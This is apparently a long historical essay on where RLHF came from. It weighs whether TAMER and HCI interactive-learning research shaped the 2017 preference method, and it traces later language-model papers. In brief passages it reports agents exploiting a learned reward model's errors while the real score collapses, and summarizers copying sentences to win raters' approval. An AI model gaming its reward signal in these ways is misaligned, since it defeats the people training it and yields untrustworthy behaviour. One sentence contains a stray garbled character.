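The announcements are also poor evidence of what the group had read. OpenAI acknowledged earlier systems in half a sentence, with links instead of names. Leike and colleagues wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough, "including" for new behaviours such as backflips, but the paper says that the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the backflip. Since that announcement was imprecise about the experiments, we shouldn't expect it to be careful about their history.

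Another problem with later accounts is that everyone knows how well RLHF turned out. TIME calls Christiano one of RLHF's "principal architects", which fairly describes his role in the 2017 method and what followed. But the description encourages readers to begin the story with him, and an interviewer who already sees him as the method's originator is less likely to ask what earlier work he had read.

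Christiano's essays are the best evidence available because he wrote them without this hindsight. They are informal and cite very little, so the absence of TAMER would be weak evidence without his remarks about which topics were standard and how his approach would differ from existing research. He probably arrived at the evaluator without drawing on TAMER or HCI research on IML, though he could have picked up the idea indirectly and forgotten where.

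A document by Christiano from before February 2016 that discussed Knox, Thomaz or Crayons would be strong evidence against this. One of his other essays might do so, most obviously "Optimizing with comparisons". His grant application to the Future of Life Institute, which supported the blog, may be a better place to look, since applicants usually have to describe earlier work. Project notes from 2016 and 2017 could show whether the group read the TAMER and PbRL papers before designing the system or only when writing it up. To show influence, the notes would also have to link a particular design decision to something the group had read.

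## Similar methods that other groups reached around 2017

If Christiano worked out the evaluator without TAMER or HCI research, other researchers should have been able to do the same. Several groups were training systems on human judgments around the time of the 2017 paper, some with no obvious connection to the HCI tradition. If one of those groups arrived at the same method, that would be good evidence that the method didn't need the tradition. Researchers from the tradition are also relevant, because they had the same deep learning software as everyone else and could have built RLHF themselves.

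### What TAMER's successors built

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) appeared five months before the 2017 preprint and challenged an assumption behind TAMER. A TAMER agent treats a trainer's signal as a judgment of an action in a given situation. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the signal also depends on how well the learner has been behaving.

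To find out, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. After each step the trainer moved a slider between −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The scores had no effect on the dog, which followed one of three fixed routines for two episodes: a bad one straight through the green squares, an alright one with a needless detour, or a good one along the shortest safe path. In the third episode every dog took the detour, so all the trainers saw the same first step. Trainers whose dog had been bad gave that step 9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. Individual scores varied widely, but the first group differed significantly from the other two.

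Christiano had also expected raters' standards to shift as a system improves, and saw this as a point in favour of comparisons. MacGlashan and colleagues kept the scores and changed what the algorithm takes them to mean. They proposed that a trainer's signal resembles the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

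Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 1 and the middle action has an advantage of about +1. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, V is about 3 and the middle action's advantage is about −1. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will therefore praise the middle action early on and criticise it later.

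MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, uses each signal to adjust the policy directly. They showed that it converges to a local optimum if the signals equal the advantage, which depends on the learner's current policy. A real trainer can only estimate that policy by watching the learner. One of them then used a Nintendo Wii controller to train a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned. For example, the trainer taught it to stay still near a ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession. When the trainer later pressed the button only once for staying still, TAMER lowered its estimate of that action and the robot drove forward. The comparison probably favours COACH, since the trainer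 was a co-author who deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for.

MacGlashan and colleagues knew TAMER well and called it an inspiration for COACH, but COACH has no reward model, which is the part of TAMER that most resembles the 2017 method.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) kept the learned model of the trainer's approval but made it a deep neural network. Peter Stone was part of the group, and the work directly continued his research with Knox. The agent played the Atari game Bowling from the two latest screens, or 51,200 pixel values. One person can't give enough feedback to train a large network on input like that, so Warnell and colleagues first trained part of the network, without human feedback, to compress the screens into 100 numbers. The trainer's feedback then only had to train a much smaller network that took those numbers as input. The program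 also stored the feedback and learned from it repeatedly, which helped because a 15-minute session produced only about 1,000 signals.

Nine people trained agents after ten minutes of practice. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after fifteen, and six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. Nine people using the original TAMER, with its linear model, made no progress. Standard deep reinforcement learning had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even after days of training.

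The result is impressive but comes from one game that suits the method. The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, so Warnell and colleagues lengthened the assumed feedback delay to as much as four seconds. A trainer would have had more trouble in a game where a mistake shows up much later.

*Deep TAMER* appeared in September 2017. Warnell and colleagues had read the June preprint, so their work is not an independent case. They pointed out that Christiano's agents needed a simulator running in the background for about ten million steps, while theirs needed a few thousand steps and an ordinary laptop. Their agent is recognisably TAMER with a bigger model, so adding deep learning to TAMER evidently did not lead directly to Christiano's algorithm. However, Warnell and colleagues may have stayed close to TAMER partly because the other approach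 had already been published.

### Reward models from outside the tradition

The closest match in overall design came from the University of Cambridge in May 2016, thirteen months before the preprint. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) worked on a telephone service that recommends restaurants. Reinforcement learning can improve how such a dialogue system chooses what to say next, but only if there is a way to judge whether the call succeeded. Researchers can judge this when they have told a paid caller what to ask for. They don't know a real caller's goal, and many callers won't stay on the line to answer questions.

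Su and colleagues trained a reward model alongside the policy. When a call ends, a neural network turns it into a list of 64 numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, then predicts whether the caller would consider the call a success. If the uncertainty is fairly low, the prediction becomes the reward. If not, the system asks the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?", and adds the answer to its data. The model allows for careless answers. A success adds 20 points, and each turn of the conversation subtracts one.

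Su and colleagues trained three policies this way on 850 calls each, asking for feedback after 454 calls in all, or about 18%. By calls 400 to 500, callers rated 91.7% of conversations successful, about the same as for a system that asked every caller. Over the next 350 calls, the success rate was 90.9%, against 87.1% for the system that always asked. They attributed the difference to their allowance for unreliable answers. The reward model was much worse at recognising failure than success. It identified only about half of the 204 calls that callers considered failures and the system hadn't asked about.

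Su and colleagues' method has much in common with the 2017 method. A model of human judgment supplies most of the reward, people give feedback throughout training, the program requests feedback only when its uncertainty is high, and the model allows for some wrong answers. However, it doesn't use comparisons, and it predicts one judgment per call instead of a reward for each step. Su and colleagues considered comparisons and wrote that people are better at relative judgements than absolute scores, which is close to Christiano's reason for using them, but rejected them as too costly. This makes sense for telephone calls, because comparing two conversations means having or reading both, whereas someone can compare two clips of a robot in a few seconds.

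They cite neither TAMER nor HCI research on IML. They cite the 2014 robotics paper by Christian Daniel and colleagues, which Christiano's group also knew, for the idea of asking a person about the most informative examples. They cite *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* for preferences. They also describe PARADISE, a framework that Marilyn Walker and colleagues proposed in 1997. It estimates a user's satisfaction from whether the task succeeded and from features of the conversation, such as its length. Other researchers later used the estimate as a reward for training dialogue systems. A model that predicted users' judgments, originally for evaluation, therefore existed eleven years before TAMER.

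PARADISE also complicates the test, because dialogue researchers study how people talk to computers and whether they are satisfied, which is human-computer interaction in the ordinary sense. Their work falls outside both senses of the HCI tradition, since it doesn't involve teaching a learning system interactively or breeding designs. Su's work is therefore evidence that a group could reach most of this design without IML or learning from human reward, but not that a field with no interest in users would have reached it.

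In July 2017, a month after the preprint, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues presented a robotics method in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) that learns how a person wants a car to drive by asking which of two trajectories the person prefers. Conferences take months to review papers, so the group must have done most of the work before the preprint came out. Dorsa Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), explains that people find it hard to demonstrate what they want from such a system or to rate a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10, so the program asks which of two manoeuvres is safer.

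Sadigh and colleagues learn a set of weights for how much each feature of the driving matters. Many sets are possible at the start, and each answer counts against those that would have predicted the opposite. The program designs its questions so that either answer will rule out a large share of the remaining sets. If the person makes no mistakes and 90% of the remaining sets favour the first trajectory, the likely answer eliminates only 10% of them. A pair of trajectories that splits the sets evenly eliminates half of them whatever the person answers. Finding the best questions is computationally intractable, but this approximation works well in practice, according to *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), an explanation from Stanford ILIAD, the lab Sadigh went on to run.

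Christiano's program picked its questions from clips the agent had already produced. Sadigh's method computes two new trajectories for each question, taking into account the car's physics and other vehicles on the road. In simulated driving, it found the desired reward faster than versions that didn't choose their questions or didn't design the trajectories, and the group then ran a study with real users. Sadigh and colleagues say they built on label ranking, a branch of machine learning that predicts how someone would order a set of options. Akrour had also credited techniques for learning to rank, so the two groups may have come to preferences through similar research.

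Sadigh has one personal link to HCI. In her dissertation, she thanks Eric Horvitz, Ashish Kapoor and Jeannette Wing for conversations that shaped her research in the summer of 2014 in Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters. Horvitz had co-written the CHI paper on ManiMatrix, a tool for steering a classifier's mistakes. But most of the dissertation is about models of drivers and formal guarantees of safety, and only one of its eleven chapters covers the preference method, so the conversations could easily have been about something else.

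The robotics group used comparisons, a learned reward and carefully chosen questions, but it didn't move quickly towards deep reward models. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), Mykel Kochenderfer, Sadigh and colleagues replaced such tightly constrained reward functions with a more flexible statistical model, three years after Christiano's group had used neural networks. They wanted to learn as much as possible from each answer, and large networks usually need a lot of data.

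### Ratings of translations

Machine translation is relevant here because RLHF later became a method for training language models. In July 2017, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber were already using the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. They noted that rating a translation is much quicker than writing one, and that companies can collect ratings for free. Facebook, for example, let users give a translation one to five stars.

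Their system first learns from human translations. It then translates new sentences, receives one rating for each, and adjusts itself to get higher ratings. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because the system learns how good its own choice was but not how good other choices would have been. A second network predicts the rating from the unfinished translation, and the system learns from the difference between the predicted and actual ratings. This reduces the effect of chance, but the second network doesn't replace the rater, so every translation still needs a rating. The experiments used about 167,000 German sentences and 165,000 Chinese ones.

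A formula, not a person, scored each of these translations by its overlap with a human translation. Nguyen and colleagues then distorted the scores to imitate human raters. They rounded them, as a star rating does, made them consistently harsh or generous, and added random variation. They based the variation on human ratings of 7,200 sentences, in which individual ratings of a translation that averaged 50 out of 100 could easily range from 20 to 80. The system still improved, and realistic levels of noise made no significant difference. These simulated raters are considerably more lifelike than Akrour's or Wilson's, but they differ from the formula only in ways the researchers anticipated.

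Nguyen and colleagues took their problem from earlier work on bandit learning for language and their algorithm from deep reinforcement learning. They cite Thomaz and Breazeal, along with a paper by Robert Loftin and colleagues on training agents with reward and punishment, as evidence that non-experts' feedback is skewed. They used this research on human reward to decide what kind of error to simulate, but it did not change their algorithm.

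They also mention in a footnote that evaluators of machine translation typically look at pairs of translations and choose the better one. Comparison was therefore already routine in this field for judging systems, though not for training them. Someone who wanted to train a translation system on comparisons would not have needed to get the idea from PbRL, let alone from HCI.

Julia Kreutzer and colleagues moved from simulated to human ratings in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They cite work on bandit feedback, reinforcement learning and learning from records of a system's past decisions. The paper came out in May 2018, eleven months after the preprint, so it cannot show whether anyone would have reached the method independently. It does continue a line of translation research that began before the preprint and had its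 own technical sources.

### Sorting the cases by what they cite

The table leaves out Kreutzer's paper because of its date. For Sadigh's paper it relies on the sources named in the abstract.

| Parentage | Work | Date | Feedback | What the feedback trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites HCI research on IML | None | | | |
| Starts from TAMER or its relatives | MacGlashan and colleagues | January 2017 | Live scores | The policy |
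| Starts from TAMER or its relatives | Warnell and colleagues | September 2017 | Live scores | A deep model of approval |
| Cites TAMER's relatives only, on how people rate | Nguyen and colleagues | July 2017 | Simulated ratings | The policy |
| Cites neither | Su and colleagues | May 2016 | Callers' verdicts | A reward model |
| Names neither (abstract) | Sadigh and colleagues | July 2017 | Comparisons | Weights in a reward function |

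The row is empty even though MacGlashan and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues, cite Knox and Stone's 2013 IUI paper, because that paper is about agents. None of the five groups, including the two that started from TAMER, names Crayons or anything like it as a source. This is stronger evidence against influence from the HCI tradition in the narrow sense than in the broad sense, since three of the five groups used research on human reward in some way.

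Su's work is the best case for independence, but Su and colleagues could still have inherited something from TAMER through Daniel's paper or other work on training robots. They also cite two papers co-written by Olivier Pietquin, who read the draft of the 2017 paper. He could have carried ideas from dialogue research to the 2017 paper, but that would not make Su's work depend on HCI.

The groups had more in common than the table suggests. Sadigh and Anca Dragan were at the University of California, Berkeley, as Christiano had been in 2016, and the 2017 preprint cites one of Dragan's papers. Nguyen's group used the same family of reinforcement learning algorithms as Christiano's Atari agents, and Warnell's ran its experiments in OpenAI's software. Deep reinforcement learning had only recently begun to work on problems such as Atari games, which probably explains much of the timing. Three groups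 that took it up in the same year could produce similar work even if they shared no older ideas.

The selection of cases is another weakness. The cases were chosen because they resemble the 2017 method, so this section would miss a group that tried to train a system from human judgments without knowing the HCI tradition, failed, and published nothing.

None of these groups combined all the parts. Su's reward model learned alongside the policy but did not use comparisons. Sadigh used comparisons, but with a simple reward function. Warnell had a deep model but trained it on live scores for a few thousand steps, and Nguyen trained a large network with no reward model. Some of these lines of research had begun to connect by October 2018, when the robotics paper *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* cited Akrour's APRIL, a dialogue paper on learning from preferences, and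 the 2017 paper. These cases support the claim that researchers could find the parts without HCI research on IML, but they are much weaker evidence about whether, or how soon, anyone else would have combined them at the 2017 paper's scale.

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) used "Reward Learning" for methods that learn a reward function from people's evaluations while the agent acts, and gave *Deep TAMER* and the 2017 paper as examples. Owain Evans had read the draft of the 2017 paper. At that level of description, the two examples are the same method, which TAMER already used in 2008. The strength of the case for independent discovery depends on how much detail two methods must share to count as the same.

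## How the language-model papers and later histories treat the earlier work

RLHF reached ordinary users through language models, and the researchers who applied it to them gave only a short history of the method. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that researchers had originally developed it for simple simulated robots and Atari games. They cited the 2017 paper as its earliest source and mentioned neither TAMER nor PbRL. Two papers from 2018 had discussed both, so accounts of the method stopped mentioning the older work at about the time researchers turned from training agents to generating text.

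### From Atari to chat assistants

In the first follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had an expert player show the agent how to play before anyone compared clips. They estimated that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time, and a rater can't favour good play that the agent never discovers. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. With both demonstrations and comparisons, agents beat a baseline that only imitated the expert in seven of nine games. Demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed, though in most of the experiments a program, rather than a person, compared the clips.

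In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a research programme. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what the agent should achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. For tasks too complicated for a person to judge alone, they proposed that agents trained this way should help the user judge the next agent.

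Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the clips with text. They started from GPT-2, a language model that had learned to predict the next piece of text, and asked people to pick the best of four continuations. A model that pursues a high score without restraint can end up writing gibberish that happens to score well. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

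R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here r is the reward model's score for text y written in response to x, ρ is the probability the original model gives y, and π is the probability the model in training gives it. The constant β sets the penalty's strength. If training has made a passage ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the passage loses about 0.23 points. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to write more cheerful or more descriptive text, which raters preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. With 60,000, it learned to summarize, but mostly by copying whole sentences.

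In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and took more care over the quality of the comparisons. Their raters preferred the largest model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own about 65% of the time, after allowing for length. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to instructions in general. To train InstructGPT, they had forty contractors write examples of good answers and rank the model's answers. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to a general assistant and updated the reward model and the policy with new feedback about once a week.

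### How the references changed

The table applies the categories used for the 2017 paper to the five papers from OpenAI and DeepMind. It leaves out the 2017 paper and later work by its authors, to show how far the group drew on other people. It covers the whole reference list for the first three papers, and the works cited in the discussions of earlier research for the last two.

| Paper | HCI research on IML | Learning from human reward | PbRL by other groups |
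|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2017 paper had eight references on PbRL and five on human reward. The number on human reward rose slightly, to seven, in Leike and colleagues' 2018 paper, before such references disappeared from later papers. Leike and colleagues cite *Policy Shaping*, which Isbell and Thomaz co-wrote, and Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article on how people teach robots, neither of which the 2017 paper cites. At least some of the group therefore knew the research on human teachers by late 2018. But the 2018 paper is a broad research agenda, and seven is a small share of its about 180 references.

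HCI research on IML had at most one reference in 2017, Knox and Stone's IUI paper, and neither 2018 paper cites it. They also don't cite Picbreeder or the other work on interactive evolution that was cited in 2017. Some of the table's placements are again arguable, but none affects the column of zeros. For example, Ibarz and colleagues cite a study in which people block an agent's unsafe actions, and the table counts it as neither human reward nor PbRL.

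The 2019 paper cites only one work on PbRL and discusses it in one sentence. In that work, Yang Gao and colleagues built an interactive tool that learns what a reader wants from a summary. The tool learns from scratch for each article, and the person who gives the feedback is also the person who wants the summary. The tool is closer to Crayons than anything Ziegler and colleagues built.

### TAMER as an alternative

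The 2018 papers also classified TAMER differently. At the end of 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that TAMER also learns a reward function. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues listed it under feedback on the policy, separately from learning from preferences. They wrote that Deep TAMER uses feedback to train the policy directly rather than to train a reward function.

Leike and colleagues put TAMER and COACH in a section on "myopic" reinforcement learning, in which the agent considers only its next reward. They acknowledged that a user could teach an agent a backflip this way without being able to do one herself, which is what the best-known demonstration of the 2017 method had shown. They objected that the user has to work out which actions will lead to good results later, so the agent is unlikely to do much better than a plan she could make herself. They added that an agent that doesn't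 look ahead has less reason to pursue harmful long-term plans, and that it might be good enough for tasks whose consequences a person can easily foresee.

Both classifications are defensible, because what a TAMER agent learns from its trainer looks like an early reward model, but the agent uses it more like a policy. In 2018 the 2017 paper's authors and their colleagues emphasised the resemblance to a policy, which makes TAMER more an alternative to their method than a predecessor.

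Ibarz and colleagues did use the human reward literature to interpret one of their results. They had expected human raters to help in games that need exploration, since a person can favour clips in which the agent is heading somewhere promising. The raters did so, but the agents then got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour to collect the predicted reward. Ibarz and colleagues noted that MacGlashan's group had already argued that people are bad at shaping reward. This was a more substantial use of the literature than most of the citations in 2017, though it explained a failure afterwards and did not change the algorithm.

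### Why the names disappeared

Language-model researchers could draw on earlier work without citing it, so the zeros in the table don't show that they owed it nothing. For example, Christiano and colleagues credited Bradley and Terry with the formula that turns two scores into the probability of a preference, and so did Ibarz and colleagues. The three language-model papers in the table use the same idea but leave the acknowledgment to the 2017 paper. Stiennon and colleagues write the probability as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which is algebraically identical to exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

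Each of the five papers shares at least two authors with the 2017 paper, so the researchers could cite their own recent work for the method and use the remaining space for language. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged "a long history of work learning such models from humans through interaction", but cited nothing for it. The examples they gave next were the 2017 paper and two papers from 2018.

The papers on text also credited other earlier work. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that research on learning to rank, mostly for search engines, had developed their approach to reward modelling. Akrour and Sadigh had credited the same branch of machine learning. Stiennon and colleagues cited, among other examples, a 2005 paper by Thorsten Joachims and colleagues, who used eye tracking to study how people choose search results. They found that clicks are unreliable as absolute judgments of a page but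 fairly reliable as evidence that the user prefers one result to another. Geri Gay, a co-author, was an HCI researcher at Cornell. The study is HCI in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside both senses of the HCI tradition because nobody in it was teaching a learning system. Its findings also support the choice of comparisons over scores, but Stiennon and colleagues cited it only as an example of learning from clicks.

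The penalty that keeps the model close to its original text is another personal link. Ziegler and colleagues took it from two papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. The second, from 2019, is about learning from people's implicit reactions in conversation. Its co-writers included Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab, who founded the study of how computers can recognise and respond to emotion, a field close to HCI. However, Jaques had already used the penalty in 2017, with a different group, to stop a model that generates sequences from drifting too far from its training. An important component of language-model RLHF therefore came from researchers with a connection to HCI, but the component is a piece of probability theory that has little to do with interaction.

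### What the labelling teams found out for themselves

HCI research could also have influenced how the researchers collected judgments. Ziegler and colleagues published their instructions to raters, which are a few lines long for each task and cite no HCI work. Their account of what went wrong includes several problems that researchers on interactive learning had already described.

Ziegler and colleagues first asked raters to score texts from 1 to 10. Two good raters would often use the scale differently, and if many scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The scores also drifted as the model improved and raters adjusted to better text. Christiano, Knox and Stone had all expected this drift, and Ziegler and colleagues reported observing it. They switched to asking raters to pick the best of several texts.

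They offered four texts at a time so that a rater had to read the original passage only once for several comparisons. Advait Sarkar and colleagues had presented a related idea at CHI in 2016. They had clinicians compare videos of patients with multiple sclerosis in sets instead of pairs, and found that this was quicker and gave more consistent labels. Like the 2017 preprint, their paper dealt with people comparing video clips to train a machine learning system, but none of the five papers in the table seems to have used it. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a study of summarization, does cite it, which is a small sign of contact between HCI research and work on RLHF.

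The copying in the 2019 summaries also came partly from how raters judged them. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccurate summaries, and a sentence copied from the article is usually accurate and quick to check. Raters preferred the model's copied sentences even to human-written summaries, and the researchers noticed the problem too late to correct it. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that more raters and averaging would not fully solve such problems. They suggested changing the question, for example by asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it.

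This is very close to the approach Amershi and colleagues had attributed to HCI in 2014, which is to change the interaction so that people make fewer errors. Ziegler and colleagues seem to have reached it through their own difficulties. They also wanted raters to be able to halt a training run. A programming mistake had reversed the reward while the researchers slept, and because raters had been told to reject sexually explicit text, the model was trained to produce only that. Their precedent was the cord that Toyota's factory workers pull to stop the production line.

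Stiennon and colleagues dealt with the mismatch mainly through training and supervision. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. The raters then agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Stiennon and colleagues cited recent research on evaluating dialogue systems to support their choice of comparisons over ratings.

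Ouyang and colleagues came closest to acknowledging the field of human-computer interaction (HCI). They listed the design of feedback interfaces among their open questions and called it "an interesting human-computer interaction problem", but cited no HCI research there. In their acknowledgements, Ziegler and Stiennon both thanked Shan Carter, a designer of interactive visualisations, for help with their figures. The papers give no comparable credit for the tools that raters used, so they don't show whether anyone with an HCI background worked on them.

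### A slower loop

The move to text also weakened the interaction between person and learner that had defined IML. Fails and Olsen had wanted Crayons to respond within three seconds. In the 2018 Atari experiments, people labelled new clips about every six hours, but the agent still depended on this feedback. When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents against a finished reward model, the agents learned to exploit its mistakes, and in some games the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed.

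Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time over those of a model trained on comparisons collected in advance. But the arrangement made the software hard to debug, and some of a poor rater's answers might go into the reward model before the system identified that rater. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting feedback in large batches, and Stiennon and colleagues did so. Ouyang and colleagues could in principle repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons and retraining, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues returned to regular updates, on a weekly schedule.

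Weekly updates still form a feedback loop, and feedback on the latest model matters for the same reason it did in 2017. But a contractor who ranks answers this week can't tell what effect their rankings had last week, because many other people's judgments went into the same update. The two-way adjustment between person and system that HCI researchers studied has largely disappeared.

The person's role also changed. Leike and colleagues wrote about aligning one agent with one user, who gives the feedback and wants the task done. For InstructGPT, customers supplied most of the prompts, contractors judged the answers, and researchers decided what counted as a good one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model therefore follows the preferences of their contractors and researchers more than those of people in general. The designer using Crayons had done all three jobs herself. HCI research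 on end users who teach their own software applies less directly to this arrangement, which may be one reason the language-model researchers didn't look for it.

### Where later histories begin

Writers who came to RLHF after ChatGPT have included some of the earlier work that had been left out, but they differ on which work to include. Nathan Lambert's book on RLHF (2025) starts its history with TAMER. The survey by Timo Kaufmann and colleagues starts from PbRL and interactive learning. In a 2023 paper on the history of RLHF, Lambert, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick went much further back, to ideas about preference and utility in philosophy and economics.

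Where an account of RLHF starts depends largely on which part the writer considers essential. If it is the learned reward model, TAMER is a good starting point, since it was arguably the first work to train an agent on a model of human approval. If it is learning from comparisons, the account starts with PbRL. Before 2017 nobody knew which of these parts would matter most. The writer's background also has some influence. Eyke Hüllermeier, one of Kaufmann's co-authors, also co-wrote *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, and their survey unsurprisingly gives PbRL a prominent place.

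A survey can name an ancestor that the original researchers barely used, because it orders similar methods by date, and TAMER did come first. Researchers who write up an experiment instead credit what they used and explain how their work differs from similar work. Lambert can therefore be right to begin with TAMER even if Christiano thought of the evaluator without it. His choice is evidence that TAMER was similar and earlier, but not evidence of what the 2017 group had read.

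Histories of RLHF can affect later citations. A student who learns from a textbook that RLHF began with Knox and Stone's TAMER will probably cite TAMER in her own papers. Any increase in citations to TAMER after 2022 may therefore reflect RLHF's success more than TAMER's influence on it, and a bibliometric study would need to separate the two.

None of these histories begins with Crayons. In a 2024 paper on types of human feedback, revised in 2025, Yannick Metz and colleagues wrote that machine learning and HCI still needed bridging. They proposed a common way of classifying feedback that covers the person and the interface as well as the model. Amershi and colleagues had called for much the same thing ten years earlier. The two fields would probably have had more in common by then if HCI research on IML had been a main source of RLHF.

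### Influence in the other direction

Knox returned to the subject after RLHF had become established, this time to study the 2017 group's method. Christiano's formula assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Stone and colleagues argued that people also consider how good the agent's decisions were. Suppose that an agent earns nothing until it reaches a door. In one clip it walks towards the door but doesn't reach it, and in another it walks away. The rewards in each clip add up to zero, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one, but most people would choose the first.

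Knox and his co-authors replaced the sum with regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. They found that regret predicted people's choices better. One of the 2017 paper's NeurIPS reviewers had suspected something similar, and TAMER rests on a related assumption. Research on human reward has therefore contributed to the theory of RLHF, though its clearest contribution came five years after the method it was meant to correct.

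By then developers had begun to replace parts of the method. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a model that learned to be helpful from contractors' comparisons but learned to be harmless from another AI system's judgments. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on human comparisons, which have their closest precedents in statistics and PbRL. It uses neither reinforcement learning nor a separate reward model. The reward model, which predicts human judgments, is the part of the earlier method that most resembles TAMER. In 2026 developers still use human comparisons, together with judgments by AI systems and automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

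## Would the method have developed the same way without the HCI tradition?

TAMER came before the 2017 paper and Christiano's group knew about it, but RLHF might have turned out the same even if Knox and Stone had never built TAMER. The answer depends on which research one imagines missing and on what would count as a different outcome.

### Three removals and three outcomes

We can imagine the history without the HCI tradition in three ways. The我 narrowest leaves out only Crayons and its successors, which are the HCI tradition in the narrow sense. A broader version also leaves out learning from human reward, including TAMER, and the broadest leaves out interactive evolution as well.

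In each case, the researchers still exist but work on something else. Deep learning, statistics and PbRL remain, except where they depended on the missing work. Nobody founds the missing field under another name before the preprint appears in June 2017, though researchers can still come up with individual ideas while doing other work. Without this condition, the exercise would test very little, because someone else might have built a system like TAMER in 2010.

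Without the HCI tradition, RLHF might never have been developed, and even now nobody would fit a reward model to human judgments and train a policy against it. It might also have come later, or at about the same time but with a difference in one of the parts that made it work. Here, "later" means a delay of at least a year, because projects like this slip by months for ordinary reasons. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalled that he had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, a schedule he now thinks was about 2.5 times too optimistic.

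### What independent discoveries can show

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that independent discoveries reveal much about what would have happened anyway. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 independent discoveries in 1922. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, explains that such lists are meant to show that several people are likely to think of an invention at about the same time once it is close to existing knowledge.

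Merton also made the stronger claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that the ones made only once need special explanation. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. This is about as close as history gets to actually removing a discovery, since work that nobody has read can't influence later scientists.

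Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's argument on more than 40 million journal articles. They treated papers as versions of the same discovery if each had independently displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. Breakthroughs tended to come in multiples, but the numbers had a long tail, which doesn't fit the Poisson distribution that Merton's model predicts. The general pattern is therefore weak evidence of how many people were close to any particular discovery. The test of sameness is also loose. It would count the 2017 paper and *Deep TAMER* as one discovery if both had displaced TAMER in later citations, even though they are quite different methods.

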